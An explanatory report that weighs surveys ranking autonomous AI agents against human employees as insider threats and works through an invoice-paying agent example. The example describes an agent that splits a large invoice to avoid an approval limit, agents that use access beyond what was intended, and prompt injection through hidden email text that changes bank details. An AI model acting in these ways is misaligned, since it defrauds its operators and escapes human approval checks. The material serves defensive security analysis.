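# How security practitioners rank autonomous AI agents against human insiders as a threat

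## What an insider is, and how AI agents come to hold an insider's access

An insider threat is the danger that someone with permission to use an organisation's systems, data or buildings will harm the organisation through that permission. Until recently, insiders were always people. Companies now give the same kind of permission to AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that plan and carry out tasks through tools and accounts with little or no step-by-step human direction. Since 2025 pollsters have asked security leaders whether agents are a greater danger than employees, and agents rank above employees in some surveys and below them in others. Results can conflict even within one survey. According to Security MEA's *AI Becomes a Rising Insider Threat, Gurucul Reports 90% Firm Impact*, the security software firm Gurucul found that 88% of organisations were concerned about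 autonomous agents acting as insiders, while 74% ranked negligent insiders as their top concern.

### The official definitions

The United States government wrote its definition of an insider to protect classified information. An executive order of October 2011 told federal agencies to set up programmes against insider threats, and a presidential policy of November 2012 defined the terms. Both texts appear in the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011). Under the policy, an insider is "any person with authorized access" to a government resource, which includes staff, buildings and equipment as well as networks and data. The insider threat is the risk that such a person will use that access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the security of the United States. The policy remains in force, and the Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024)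 explains to agencies how to meet its twenty-six minimum standards.

Companies tend to encounter definitions from two other American bodies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advises private firms as well as government. Its *Defining Insider Threats* extends the term to people who used to have access and to people who merely know the organisation well, and it counts "malicious, complacent, or unintentional acts". The CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University has collected more than 3,000 insider cases since 2001. Its *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) defines the threat as the potential for someone with past or present access to critical assets to use it, "either maliciously or unintentionally", in a way that could hurt the organisation. *Insider Threat Overview* (Costa and Ditmore, 2022) lists what CERT includes,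 from espionage and fraud to the accidental loss of equipment.

None of these definitions requires bad intent. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reduces them to authorised access and an action that can cause damage, whether or not the damage is intended. An employee causes an insider incident by selling a customer list or by mailing it to the wrong address.

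Britain later adopted the same kind of definition. Until 2023, its National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) reserved the word "insider" for a person who exploits legitimate access, or intends to, for unauthorised purposes. The new definition covers anyone who has or had authorised access. To explain the change, NPSA's *Changes to Insider Risk Definitions* cites a literature review in which most definitions were based on access rather than malice. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) points out that the change makes everyone in an organisation an insider, whereas the old wording covered only a small and dangerous minority. This matters when reading a poll, because respondents using the older definition will compare AI agents with a few thieves and spies, while those using the newer one will compare them with the entire workforce.

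The American and British definitions all refer to a person or an individual, and practitioners disagree about whether they should also cover software. CISA's revised guide of September 2026 does not settle the question, because its new material on AI covers only AI used to manipulate or deceive, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*.

Practitioners commonly sort insiders into three types. Morey Haber of the security firm BeyondTrust uses the split in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026):

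- A malicious insider misuses access on purpose, for instance by copying designs before joining a competitor.
- A negligent insider causes harm through carelessness or mistake.
- A compromised insider is someone whose account or judgement an outsider has taken over, by stealing a password or by posing convincingly as the boss.

TechTarget's *Agentic AI's role in amplifying and creating insider risks* reports that the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, attributed 53% of insider events to negligence or error, 27% to malice and 20% to compromised or manipulated users. CISA instead separates negligence, where someone knows the rule and ignores it, from accidents, and has no category for compromised insiders. It classifies an employee's click on a link in a fraudulent email as an accident. So the boundary between insiders and outside attackers was already blurred before agents arrived. When a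 criminal logs in with a stolen password, one company will record an insider incident and another an outside attack.

### How an agent gets its access

An AI agent works in a loop, whereas a chatbot returns one answer to each request. The agent's language model breaks a goal into steps and picks a tool for the next one, such as a search, a database query or an email program. Software runs the tool and feeds the result back to the model, which revises the plan and continues until the task is done. Memory carries information between steps and sometimes between jobs. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) grades such systems by autonomy, meaning how much a system may do before a person must approve or can intervene. The scale starts at level 0, where a model only answers. At level 2 the system uses tools according to preset logic. At level 3 it plans,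 acts and checks its own work with little oversight, and at level 4 it does so continuously, which Lazer and colleagues rate as very high risk and hard to audit.

The model itself produces only text. To move a file or make a payment, the surrounding software has to send a request to another system, with proof that it is authorized to do so. Companies supply that proof in three main ways.

An employee can let an agent work under the employee's own account, with access to whatever the employee can open. A careful employee limits the agent to a few functions and can withdraw the permission later, though some carelessly hand over a password instead. An administrator can also create a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. Or the company can issue an API token, a long string of characters that a program attaches to each request it sends to another program, and that gives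 access to anyone who has it.

Service accounts, keys and tokens are collectively called non-human identities, and companies had many of them before AI agents. DTEX, an insider-risk software vendor, says there are 82 machine identities for every human one and that 42% have privileged or sensitive access. These figures cover machine identities in general and don't count AI agents separately, but they suggest how easily one more account could go unnoticed.

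TechTarget reports that Rob Juncker, chief product officer of the email security firm Mimecast, described such a case at a conference in 2026. An employee gave an agent their own credentials so that it could gather research data. The agent copied the company's entire OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, to an outside cloud account. When the employee left the company, nobody disabled the login because the agent was still using it, and the agent kept running. The story illustrates how an agent can keep the access an employee delegated to it after the employee leaves. It doesn't show how often this happens, and Juncker named no company and works for a firm that sells security products.

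Nobody noticed sooner because logs don't record the purpose of a request. A typical entry gives the time, the account, the file or function, and whether the system allowed the request. An agent on delegated permissions leaves entries under the employee's name, and an agent on a service account leaves entries that look like those of any other scheduled program. *In the AI Era, Insider Threats Are Not Just Human, They're Artificial*, a blog post from the vendor Vectra AI, describes agents that log in legitimately, open systems they may open and move data where they may move it. Rex Booth, chief information security officer at the identity firm SailPoint, told SecureWorld that once someone or something is using legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a compromised account.

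Human insiders have long posed this difficulty, and traditional access controls do not solve it. DISA's *Mission Assurance for Senior Leaders*, a US defence agency's briefing sheet, says these controls won't stop insiders because insiders already have access. Logs can still help. Security tools eventually caught Juncker's runaway agent because it made more requests than a human could. An agent that works at a modest pace on its usual task would give no such signal.

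### The invoice agent

A manufacturer might put an AI agent in its accounts department. Each morning the agent opens emails from suppliers, reads the amount and bank details on each invoice, and compares them with the purchase order and the stored supplier record. If everything matches and the bill is no more than $10,000, the agent instructs the bank to pay. Larger bills wait for the accounts manager. The agent uses permissions delegated by the manager to read the mailbox, a service account to work in the accounting system, and an API token to send payment requests to the bank.

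An invoice for $9,400 normally leaves three traces: the manager's account opened a message, the service account updated a record, and a valid token requested a payment. All three could look just as normal when the money is misdirected, which can happen in at least five ways.

*The agent makes an error.* A supplier resends an unpaid invoice as a reminder, with a new reference number, and the agent pays both copies. Juncker's talk described a real case, again without naming the company, in which marketing agents with access to all customer data and no human check emailed that data to the wrong clients and copied in competitors.

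*The agent pursues a goal nobody intended.* The manager has told it to keep late payments at zero. A $28,000 invoice would have to wait for approval, so the agent enters it as three smaller invoices and pays them at once. The manager would have sent the goods back. Researchers call this misalignment. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, list sabotage and covert attempts to gain extra access among the behaviours models have shown in research settings. They cite only occasional anomalies in deployed systems, and caution that behaviour in controlled adversarial tests may not carry over to those systems.

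*An outsider plants instructions.* This is called prompt injection. For example, an email contains white text on a white background that tells any AI tool reading it to replace the supplier's bank details. The agent follows the instruction and pays a thief. Juncker showed an email with text hidden this way, which told AI tools to search the user's inbox for financial information and send it to an outside address.

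*An outsider steals the credentials.* A thief finds the agent's bank token in a configuration file and uses it to send payment requests directly to the bank. The agent takes no part in the theft, but the bank's log records the payments as the agent's.

*An employee misdirects the agent.* A clerk adds a company he secretly owns to the supplier list and tells the agent to pay its bills. Or a clerk with no bad intent switches off the purchase-order check to clear a backlog, and the agent pays a fake invoice.

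The official definitions, written for people, give no rule for sorting these losses, so whoever designs a survey or keeps an incident record has to choose one. These are the plausible choices:

| Cause of the loss | Agent incident? | Insider incident? | Outside-attacker incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own error | Yes | If "insider" includes software, or if the blame falls on a careless manager | No |
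| Goal nobody intended | Yes | If "insider" includes software, or if the blame falls on whoever wrote the instruction | No |
| Prompt injection | Yes, since the agent made the payment | If the agent counts as a compromised insider | Yes, since an outsider wrote the text |
| Stolen credentials | Only if the record goes by whose identity made the request | If a stolen non-human account counts as a compromised insider | Yes |
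| Employee misdirects the agent | Only if the record counts every incident in which an agent took part | Yes, malicious or negligent | Only if an outsider recruited the employee or sent the fake invoice |

Poll respondents can classify prompt injection under any of the threat categories. Asked about the $9,400 stolen from the manufacturer, the head of security may describe an outside attack that arrived by email. The engineer who manages accounts may blame an agent with too much access, and the auditor may blame a manager who lent out a mailbox and never required a phone call before a change of bank details. Although all three agree on the facts, each would choose a different answer in a poll on the greatest threat to the company.

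### Three forms of question

The form of the question is a second source of disagreement. In an *agreement question*, respondents read a claim, such as "AI agents are now a greater insider threat than employees", and say whether they agree. A yes doesn't show how much greater they think the threat is or where they would rank outside attackers. Respondents can also agree without giving up any other answer.

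A *single-choice question* makes the respondent pick one option from a list. The shares add up to 100%, so one threat's share can rise only if another's falls, and the result depends heavily on how the list divides the threats. Suppose that 60 of 100 respondents worry most about employees and 40 about agents. Employees come first if the list has a single entry for them. But if it lists malicious and negligent employees separately, the same 60 people may split into 35 and 25, which puts agents first with 40.

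A *select-all question* lets the respondent tick every threat that applies, so the percentages can add up to far more than 100. They show how many respondents worry about each threat, but not which threat worries them most.

This makes Gurucul's two figures seem less odd. An organisation can be concerned about agents and still rank negligent insiders first. If both percentages refer to the full sample, at least 62% of the organisations gave both answers.

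## What security leaders say about agents as a way into their systems

Security firms often describe AI agents as a new part of the *attack surface*, all the points where someone can enter or manipulate a system. The phrase appears in the titles or chapter headings of three widely quoted polls from 2025 and 2026. These polls cover a different danger from most insider surveys, because the attacker may be an outsider who never logs in.

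### From an email to a payment

An ordinary accounting program keeps data and commands apart. Text in the field for a supplier's address stays an address, even if it reads like an order. A language model receives its task and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it has no reliable way to tell which sentences come from its employer. Prompt injection exploits that weakness. Against the manufacturer's invoice agent, it would take four steps:

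1. The agent reads untrusted content. Anyone who knows the accounts department's address can send it an email.
2. The model treats part of the email as an instruction. A line about new bank details becomes one more thing to do.
3. The agent calls a tool with valid credentials, so the accounting system accepts the change and the bank accepts the payment.
4. The result passes to other systems before anyone looks. The thief's bank details are now in the supplier record, so next month's payments go to him too, and any program that copies the record copies the false details.

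Greater autonomy adds the most risk at the last step, when the agent acts on what it has read. A chatbot with no tools can misread a planted sentence just as easily, but its answer goes to a person, who may wonder why the supplier has moved its account abroad. An autonomous agent acts without that person's review. Autonomy also adds some risk at the reading step, because an agent that picks its own sources will read more text written by strangers. The power of the credentials is a separate matter, since a company can give too much access to a program with no autonomy. If the manufacturer raises its limit for unapproved payments from $10,000 to $50,000, the model is no easier to fool, but one planted sentence can trigger a payment five times as large before a person sees it.

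Vendors make the same point in stronger terms. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Predictions for Autonomous AI* (2025) warns that "one forged command can start an automated disaster". Vendors disagree about where to stop such an attack, and each tends to favour the stage its own product addresses. HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI models, lists prompt injection among five threats to watch in its *AI Threat Landscape 2026* and warns that attackers routinely get past models' guardrails. Geoffrey Mattson, chief executive of the access management vendor SecureAuth, argues in the company's *2026* (2026) that the real weakness is what a compromised agent can reach, and that companies should check the agent's authorisation at every resource it touches.

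*83% of Companies Plan to Deploy AI Agents. 29% Can Secure Them* (2026) quotes the IT site Spiceworks, which likens an agent to a new employee who works at machine speed and "rarely questions unusual instructions". The comparison is apt because fraudsters have long emailed such instructions to accounts clerks, and a clerk who believes them acts with valid credentials, as an agent does. This kind of attack explains why agents worry security staff, but it doesn't establish that an agent is a worse risk than a clerk.

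### The degrees of concern behind Darktrace's 92%

The largest of the three polls, *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), comes from Darktrace, which sells AI-based security software. The company surveyed more than 1,500 people in 14 countries. Darktrace calls them security leaders, but the survey's introduction lists administrators and practitioners alongside IT leaders and chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives responsible for their companies' security.

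The headline result is that 92% are concerned about the use of AI agents across the workforce and its effect on security. Respondents rated their concern about "the security implications of the following AI technologies" in their own organisation. Darktrace's chart identifies the three sets of answers only by number. If they follow the order of its other charts, they are:

| Technology | Extremely concerned | Very | Moderately | Last tier, labelled "Not" |
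|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party AI tools, such as Copilot or ChatGPT | 14% | 30% | 32% | 14% |
| Models built or customised in-house | 10% | 24% | 37% | 18% |
| AI agents | 15% | 30% | 32% | 16% |

For agents, the top three levels of concern add up to 77%. The total reaches 92%, allowing for rounding, only if the 16% labelled "Not" is included. Every row adds up to less than 100%, so the chart probably omits a fifth answer such as "not at all concerned", and "Not" probably means something like "not very concerned". If so, the 92% includes people who told Darktrace that agents didn't worry them much.

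Other outlets report a lower figure for the same survey. OODA Loop's *Over 75 percent of cybersecurity professionals worry about AI agent risks* and BriefGlance's *Darktrace Finds 76% of Security Pros Worry About AI Agent Risks* are both consistent with counting only the top three levels of concern. Darktrace's own executive summary prints the sentence about concern over agents twice, once with 92% and once with 87%. The share who were extremely or very concerned is 45%.

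That is almost the same as the share for Copilot and ChatGPT, 44%. In Darktrace's breakdown by industry, agents tie with third-party tools in the public sector and come one to five points lower in finance, healthcare, manufacturing and education. If autonomy were the main source of alarm, agents should score well above a chatbot. They probably don't because the respondents' most common worry about AI in general, at 61%, was the exposure of sensitive data, and an employee can expose data by pasting it into a chatbot.

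Darktrace also put a separate question about attacks in which criminals use AI. The answers were:

- phishing emails tailored to the victim: 50%
- automated scanning for weaknesses and chaining them together: 45%
- malware that adapts: 40%
- fraud with a faked voice: 40%
- AI-assisted credential stuffing, which means trying stolen passwords on many accounts: 37%
- fraud with a faked video: 35%
- insider misuse aided by generative AI: 22%

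The shares add up to 269%, so respondents could evidently pick several. The list has no entry for a company's own agents. Its only insider entry covers people who misuse their access with AI's help, which excludes employees who steal files without AI or send them to the wrong address. The 92% and 22% figures therefore don't show that agents worry security staff four times as much as insiders do. The 92% includes every degree of concern about a technology, while the 22% is the share who selected a single method of attack.

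### How a reader poll became a survey of CISOs

In January 2026, Dark Reading, a news site for security professionals, published a reader poll under the headline "2026: The Year Agentic AI Becomes the Attack-Surface Poster Child". Readers chose which of four predictions was most likely to come true that year. SecureAuth lists the results:

- agentic AI attacks: 48%
- deepfake threats: 29%
- cyber risk becoming a priority for company boards: 13%
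- adoption of passwordless login: 10%

Only two of the poll's options were threats, and neither was ransomware or insiders. The others were a change in what boards pay attention to and an improvement in security. Of the readers who picked a threat, 62% picked agents. SecureAuth doesn't report the number of votes, and readers who choose to answer a website's poll are not a representative sample of the profession.

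Dark Reading's introduction to the poll, which OODA Loop's *2026* (2026) reproduces, describes the options as the "top 4" predictions, the ones experts had sent in most often. In a transcript of the journalists' discussion before the poll, reposted by Red Sky Alliance, Rob Wright of Dark Reading explained that companies, executives and public relations people had emailed their predictions for 2026, and that the journalists had used an AI program to condense them into a list of ten. The poll's options are first, third, fifth and tenth on that list, so they don't look like its top four. Attacks through suppliers were fourth but were left out of the poll. Ransomware and insiders were not on the list.

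In the transcript, the winning prediction on Wright's list is that agentic AI and autonomous systems will become "primary targets for threat actors". Readers who voted for it were forecasting that outsiders would attack agents, and they could still have believed that careless employees would cost companies more.

Other websites then misreported the result. Kiteworks' *Agentic AI*, from a vendor of secure file sharing, names the four options correctly but calls agents the "single most dangerous attack vector", although readers were forecasting what was likely, not ranking dangers. Claw Times repeats the phrase and credits Kiteworks. *The Agent Governance Stack*, a post on the blogging platform Hashnode, places agents "ahead of deepfakes, ransomware, and supply chain compromise", but only one of those three was among the options readers were given.

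CallSphere's *Dark Reading* departs furthest from the original poll. CallSphere, which sells AI voice agents, describes the readers who responded as "48% of CISOs" and the poll as a Dark Reading survey of 500 CISOs and security leaders in North America and Europe. A second CallSphere article, *2026 Is the Year Agentic AI Becomes the Top Attack Surface*, repeats the claim about CISOs. According to CallSphere, the survey also found that 83% of enterprises were planning or deploying agents while 29% had security measures designed for them. *83% of Companies Plan to Deploy AI Agents. 29% Can Secure Them* attributes both figures to a report by the network equipment maker Cisco and treats the Dark Reading poll as separate. CallSphere appears to have merged the two, and a reader who sees only its version would mistake a website poll for a large survey of executives.

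Better-documented surveys also put AI near the top of security staff's worries, though their results cover far more than agents and don't isolate them. SC Media's *Cybersecurity professionals cite agentic AI, LLMs, and cloud infrastructure breaches* reports on a 2026 survey by the security vendor Bitdefender of over 1,200 professionals in six countries. Internal AI systems and language models, including chatbots, were the main concern for 45%, and cloud systems for 44%. The security firm Team8 interviewed more than 110 security leaders at major enterprises and found, according to Cybersecurity Dive, that AI ranked above vulnerability management, data loss prevention and third-party risk among their priorities.

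### SailPoint's comparison with people

SailPoint's *AI agents* (2025) comes closest to comparing agents with employees. SailPoint, which sells software that manages who and what may log in to a company's systems, commissioned the market research firm Dimensional Research to survey 353 IT professionals on five continents. It announced the results on 28 May 2025. All respondents had security responsibilities at companies with at least 1,000 employees, and 18% were executives. The questionnaire defined agents as autonomous systems that "perceive, make decisions, and take action" towards specific goals.

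SailPoint reports that 96% of these professionals consider agents a growing security threat, while 98% of their organisations plan to expand the use of agents within a year. When asked "In your experience, are AI agents a growing security risk?", 66% answered yes and 30% chose "No, but they will be in the future". SailPoint added the two groups together to get 96%. The remaining 4% expected no change, so 34% of the sample denied that the risk was growing at the time.

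The 98% includes every respondent who expected at least one team to deploy new agents over the next 12 months. Only 2% said that none of their teams would. A single new tool on the support desk was enough for SailPoint to count a respondent as expanding, and no one team was named by more than 38%. The two figures are compatible, though SailPoint calls them a "striking paradox". A risk can grow because companies are deploying more agents, and it can still be small while it grows.

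Respondents worried most about what an agent can reach and what it might do there by mistake, which doesn't closely fit the report's subtitle, *The new attack surface*. Asked what makes an agent a security risk, 60% chose its access to privileged data and 58% its unintended actions. Only 38% chose the possibility that an internal bad actor could use it, and 29% that an outsider could hack it. Some of the 57% who chose the sharing of privileged data may have had prompt injection attacks in mind. SailPoint describes the 38% as having "reported incidents", although the answer they chose concerned only what could happen.

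Only 20% of respondents said that their agents had never performed an unintended action. Among the rest, agents had accessed unintended systems at 39% of companies and revealed access credentials at 23%. In its summary, SailPoint calls these systems "unauthorized" instead of "unintended," but an agent's credentials may allow it to open a system that its owner never meant it to use.

The summary also claims that respondents consider agents a greater risk than "both machine and human identities". When asked "In your opinion, do AI agents present a greater risk than other machine identities?", 72% said yes, but there was no matching question about people. Respondents instead ticked ways agent identities differ from human ones: 54% said that agents often need access to more systems and data, 40% that they are harder to govern, and 34% that they get access faster, while 10% saw no difference.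 These are plausible reasons to fear an agent more than an employee, but a respondent could tick all of them and still expect employees to do more harm.

Concern about agents is widespread, though much of it is moderate or about the future. Darktrace, Dark Reading and SailPoint did not ask respondents whether an agent or an employee was the greater threat.

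## The view that agents are a greater threat than employees

Some security executives consider AI agents a greater threat than employees, mainly because of what an agent could do with an insider's access. Two surveys from early 2026, one by the fraud prevention company Arkose Labs and one by the digital identity company Keyfactor, appear to show that most security professionals agree.

### Whitmore's superuser problem

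Wendi Whitmore, chief security intelligence officer at Palo Alto Networks, made the best-known case for this view in a January 2026 interview with the technology news site The Register. According to SC Media's *AI agents shape up to be leading insider threat this year* (2026), she described a "superuser problem", in which agents gain wide access without proper oversight. A superuser is an account that can open, change or delete anything on a system.

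An agent can gradually approach that status. The manufacturer's invoice agent starts with a mailbox, an accounting account and a bank token. Then an administrator lets it issue credit notes because the sales team wants it to handle refunds, and lets it add new suppliers because the purchasing team wants that too. Each permission makes sense when the administrator grants it, and nobody has much reason to remove it later.

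Whitmore also warned of "doppelganger" agents that could approve transactions or contracts on behalf of executives. These would weaken the remaining human checks. The accounts manager must approve the manufacturer's bills above $10,000, but if the manager's own agent approves them instead, a deceptive email that gets past the invoice agent may get past the manager's agent too.

Palo Alto Networks' *6 Predictions for the AI Economy*, which Whitmore introduces, predicts that attackers will make agents, rather than people, their primary target. A single well-made prompt injection would give them "an autonomous insider at their command", which could make trades, delete backups or copy the whole customer database.

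Whitmore does not rank agents above employees in her published remarks. SC Media's headline describes agents as shaping up to be the "leading" insider threat, but its article reports only that she called them a major internal risk, and Today's General Counsel's *AI Agents Are an Emerging Insider Risk Companies Can't Ignore* (2026) calls the threat "significant". Her warning also depends on companies giving agents too many permissions, and she thinks agents can help security teams by fixing code, scanning logs and handling alerts. The ranking comes from her colleague Helmut Reisinger, who runs the company's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Techzine's *AI agents are the perfect insider*, which draws on an interview with him, reported that the company believes the threat from agents is "potentially even greater than the risk posed by humans".

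Palo Alto Networks has a strong commercial interest in this view. It predicts wide adoption of an "AI firewall", which it describes as the only thing capable of stopping attacks at machine speed. Techzine lists the company's own products in this area, including Prisma AIRS, which monitors AI systems while they run, and the identity security business of CyberArk, which the company bought for $25 billion.

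### The agent and the clerk

People who see agents as the greater threat usually begin with the fact that agents have valid credentials. In Global Security Mag's *Are AI agents the next insider threat?*, Ryan McCurdy of the database software firm Liquibase points out that access controls do little against an agent that an attacker has taken over, because it "may still be doing exactly what it has permission to do". But a clerk who does the same job as the invoice agent may also be acting within their permissions. Valid credentials explain why an agent counts as an insider, so the case for calling it a worse insider than the clerk has to rest on some other difference between them.

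The most obvious reason agents might be a greater threat is their speed. Palo Alto Networks warns of agents that misuse tools and widen their own access "at speeds that defy human intervention". Suppose a thief replaces every supplier's bank details. The clerk might send a few dozen payments before someone noticed. An agent that took ten seconds over each could send 360 payments of $9,400 in an hour, about $3.4 million. The manufacturer could prevent this by capping the number of payments per hour, so the danger depends partly on whether it has set a cap.

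Reisinger told Techzine that the average time between a break-in and the theft of data had fallen over three years from nine days to one day, and that the fastest case took 72 minutes. He attributes this speed to attackers' use of AI. The figures describe intruders, not companies' own agents, but they suggest how little time a security team may have to react.

Agents also work all the time. Reisinger calls an agent "a perfect insider" because it doesn't need sleep. It can do damage 168 hours a week, compared with an employee's 40. Security teams also lose a warning sign, since an agent is always logged in at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, when an employee's login would look suspicious.

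The argument from broad permissions is stronger, because an agent can chain permissions together. Accounts departments usually divide the work so that whoever edits supplier records can't also release payments. A dishonest clerk therefore needs an accomplice, but an agent that holds both permissions can act alone. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Agents as Both Third-Party Risk and Insider Threat* describes an office bot with service accounts and API keys that begins to move across systems "you once thought were separate". An administrator who reviews permissions one at a time can miss this danger because it lies in the combinations, and twenty permissions make 190 pairs.

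Kevin Surace, chief executive of the security firm TokenCore, told Global Security Mag that agents are "like interns with root access and no fear of HR" (root access is unrestricted control of a computer system). Employees know they could lose their jobs or go to prison for theft, whereas these threats don't deter agents. However, agents also lack the usual motives for theft, such as debts, a grudge against the boss or a new employer to impress, though an attacker or a badly worded goal could give them another reason to steal.

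Finally, an agent's activity looks routine in the logs, so investigators may struggle to work out what it did. Stevenson calls this an "attribution crisis" in *97% of Enterprises Expect a Major AI Agent Security Incident*, a blog post for Arkose. In Arkose's survey, only 26% of respondents were very confident they could definitively prove that an agent was involved in an incident.

These points are good reasons to think that one bad incident with an agent could be larger than one with a clerk and go unnoticed for longer. But ranking the two threats also requires an estimate of how often each kind of incident happens, which these points don't include. If the average loss through an agent were five times that through a clerk, but clerks caused ten times as many losses, clerks would cost the company twice as much.

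### Arkose's 87%

The *2026 Agentic AI Security Report* from Arkose Labs provides the most direct survey evidence for this view. Arkose reports that 87% of respondents agreed that agents with valid credentials are "a greater insider threat risk than human employees". Arkose conducted the survey in February 2026 with TechStudio, part of Energize Marketing. The 300 respondents worked in security, fraud, identity and AI at large organisations in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region.

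Unlike the polls on the attack surface, this one compares agents with employees. It asked whether respondents agreed with a claim, so the 87% probably includes some people who would agree with almost any claim. Respondents could also compare one agent with one employee, or all the company's agents with its entire workforce, and could use either the narrow or the broad definition of an insider. Some may have been thinking about the near future, since 97% expected a material security or fraud incident involving agents within a year.

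Security leaders were one of four groups among the 300 respondents, and their figure was 85%. However, SecurityInfoWatch's *Agentic AI Threats Surge Ahead of Security Spending, New Research Finds* (2026) describes all the respondents as "enterprise security leaders", and Arkose Labs (2026) uses a similar phrase in its press release. Some respondents were not executives, including a principal security engineer and a senior manager in fraud analytics whom Arkose quotes.

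Arkose states a margin of error of ±5.6% at a 95% confidence level. For a random sample, the standard formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where n is the number of respondents and p is the share who gave a particular answer. The margin is widest when p is one half, and for 300 people it then comes to 5.66 points. Arkose's figure is therefore correct, apart from being rounded down. At 87% the margin shrinks to 3.8 points, which gives a range of about 83% to 91%. But the formula covers only the luck of the draw in a random sample. Arkose doesn't explain how TechStudio found its respondents, and no margin of error allows for a badly chosen sample or a leading question.

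Arkose has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells Titan, a platform that identifies visitors to a company's online services, "starting with AI agents", and controls what they may do there. In November 2025 it announced an earlier study in which most organisations weren't prepared to tell malicious agents from legitimate ones, and said that this was "creating a significant market opportunity" (Arkose Labs, 2025). But Titan seems to deal mostly with visitors from outside, so the finding about agents that work inside a company promotes it less directly than a finding about hostile agents at the login page would.

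The survey's result on attribution raises a more serious difficulty. If 87% agreed with the claim and only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent's involvement in an incident, then at least 61% ranked agents above employees without that confidence. They can't have reached their view by comparing the number of incidents of each kind. An advocate can reasonably reply that a threat nobody can trace is more dangerous than one somebody can, but that also means the 87% is better evidence of what respondents fear than of what has happened to their companies.

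### AI executives and identity leaders

Arkose also breaks the answers down by job. It doesn't publish the size of each group. Four equal groups would average 88% and not 87%, so the sizes must differ a little, but 75 people in each is a fair working assumption:

| Group | Share who agreed | Number who agreed, if the group had 75 people |
|---|---|---|
| AI executives | 100% | 75 |
| Fraud leaders | 91% | 68 |
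| Security leaders | 85% | 64 |
| Identity leaders | 76% | 57 |

Identity leaders run the systems that decide who and what may log in. Arkose Labs says their figure is lower because they already manage service accounts and automated credentials, "making the risk appear more familiar and less urgent". The word "appear" suggests that Arkose thinks they underrate the danger.

Identity leaders were the least alarmed group in the survey, even though they know the most about machine credentials, which are supposedly what makes agents so dangerous. Perhaps they have seen that limited permissions and expiring keys work. But AI executives presumably know more about how agents behave, and all of them agreed that agents are a greater threat than employees. Someone who has watched agents do unexpected things may have good reason to worry, however well the identity team manages its keys.

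Some of these gaps may be too small to need an explanation. If each group had 75 people, identity leaders and security leaders would differ by seven people, or about nine percentage points. The margin of error on that difference is nearly 13 points either way, so the true difference could easily be zero. Even if the two groups held identical views, samples of this size would differ by at least that much about 15% of the time. Unequal group sizes would not make the gap statistically significant either. For a nine-point gap to pass the usual 5% threshold, each group would need about 150 people, and the two groups would then make up the whole sample.

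The gap between AI executives and identity leaders is unlikely to be due to chance. It would mean that 18 of the 150 people in the two groups didn't agree, and that all 18 were identity leaders. If the groups held the same views, the chance of such a lopsided split would be less than one in 100,000. AI executives also differ clearly from security leaders, with a corresponding chance of less than one in 1,000. For fraud leaders and identity leaders, the chance is about 2%, which is weak evidence of a difference when there are six pairs of groups to compare.

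The survey is good evidence that AI executives are more worried than identity and security leaders, at least among the people TechStudio reached. It is much weaker evidence that identity leaders are unusually calm. Defenders of the main finding can point out that three quarters of the least worried group still agreed.

### Keyfactor's 69%

In the headline of a survey published on 29 January, Keyfactor (2026) reported that two-thirds of companies say AI agents are "a Bigger Security Risk Than Humans". Wakefield Research surveyed 450 cybersecurity professionals in North America and Europe, all at companies with at least 1,000 employees. The headline is based on the answers of 69% of respondents, or about 310 people.

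Those 310 people were answering a narrower question. Keyfactor has described it in more than one way, and the fullest description is in Keyfactor's *What Is Agentic AI Security?*:

| Where the wording appears | Danger from AI | Danger from people |
|---|---|---|
| Headline of the press release | "AI agents" | "humans" |
| Text of the press release | "vulnerabilities in AI agents and autonomous systems" | "human misuse of AI" |
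| Keyfactor's article on agentic AI security | "AI-based vulnerabilities", including weaknesses in agents and autonomous systems | "human misuse of AI" |

The article adds that respondents were judging threats to their organisation's identity and security systems "in the coming year". Its version is probably the closest of the three to the original question, because it keeps details that the others leave out. In it, agents are only one example of a wider class, so a respondent might have been thinking of a flaw in a chatbot.

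The headline also widens the human side of the comparison from people who misuse AI to people in general. If an outsider's email tricks the manufacturer's invoice agent into changing a supplier's bank details, the thief has exploited an AI vulnerability. If a clerk tells the agent to pay a company he secretly owns, that is human misuse of AI. But if the clerk opens the supplier record himself and types in his own account number, the theft fits neither side of Keyfactor's comparison. The comparison also excludes cases where an employee emails the customer list to the wrong address or gives a password to a caller posing as the IT department.

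Of these professionals, 69% expected flaws in AI systems to threaten them more than people who misuse those systems, so a company that trains its staff to use AI responsibly but leaves its agents unsecured would be ignoring what most of them consider the larger problem. The result doesn't show that they rank agents above employees, because the question left out most of the ways employees cause harm. It also doesn't compare two kinds of insider, because outsiders often cause the damage by exploiting a vulnerability in an agent.

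Keyfactor could reply that employees now use AI for so much of their work that "human misuse of AI" covers a growing share of what they do wrong. That may be true, and it would make the question match the headline more closely over time. But a respondent who thought careless passwords were the biggest threat could still have sided with the 69%.

Keyfactor sells technology that issues and manages digital certificates, which let a machine or program prove its identity. The company announced a version for AI agents on 10 November, eleven weeks before it released the survey (Keyfactor, 2025). The survey also found that 86% agreed that agents can't be fully trusted without unique digital identities, which is close to what the product provides. In Keyfactor's *Digital Trust Digest*, chief executive Jordan Rackie argues that agents need the same rigour as employees, who wouldn't be allowed to work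 without an identity, defined permissions and accountability. This is a sensible argument for treating agents as strictly as people, whether or not agents are the greater danger.

### Replies to the critics

Almost everyone quoted so far works for a company that sells security products. This is a fair reason for caution, though a vendor may sell its products because it believes the threat is real. A few buyers of such products also hold the view. In Okta's *AI agents are the new insider threat* (2026), Mrityunjay Gautam, chief information security officer of the grocery delivery company Instacart, describes agents as "thinking entities" that could become the ultimate insider threat. Okta sells identity software and chose to publish him, but Gautam's job is to protect Instacart.

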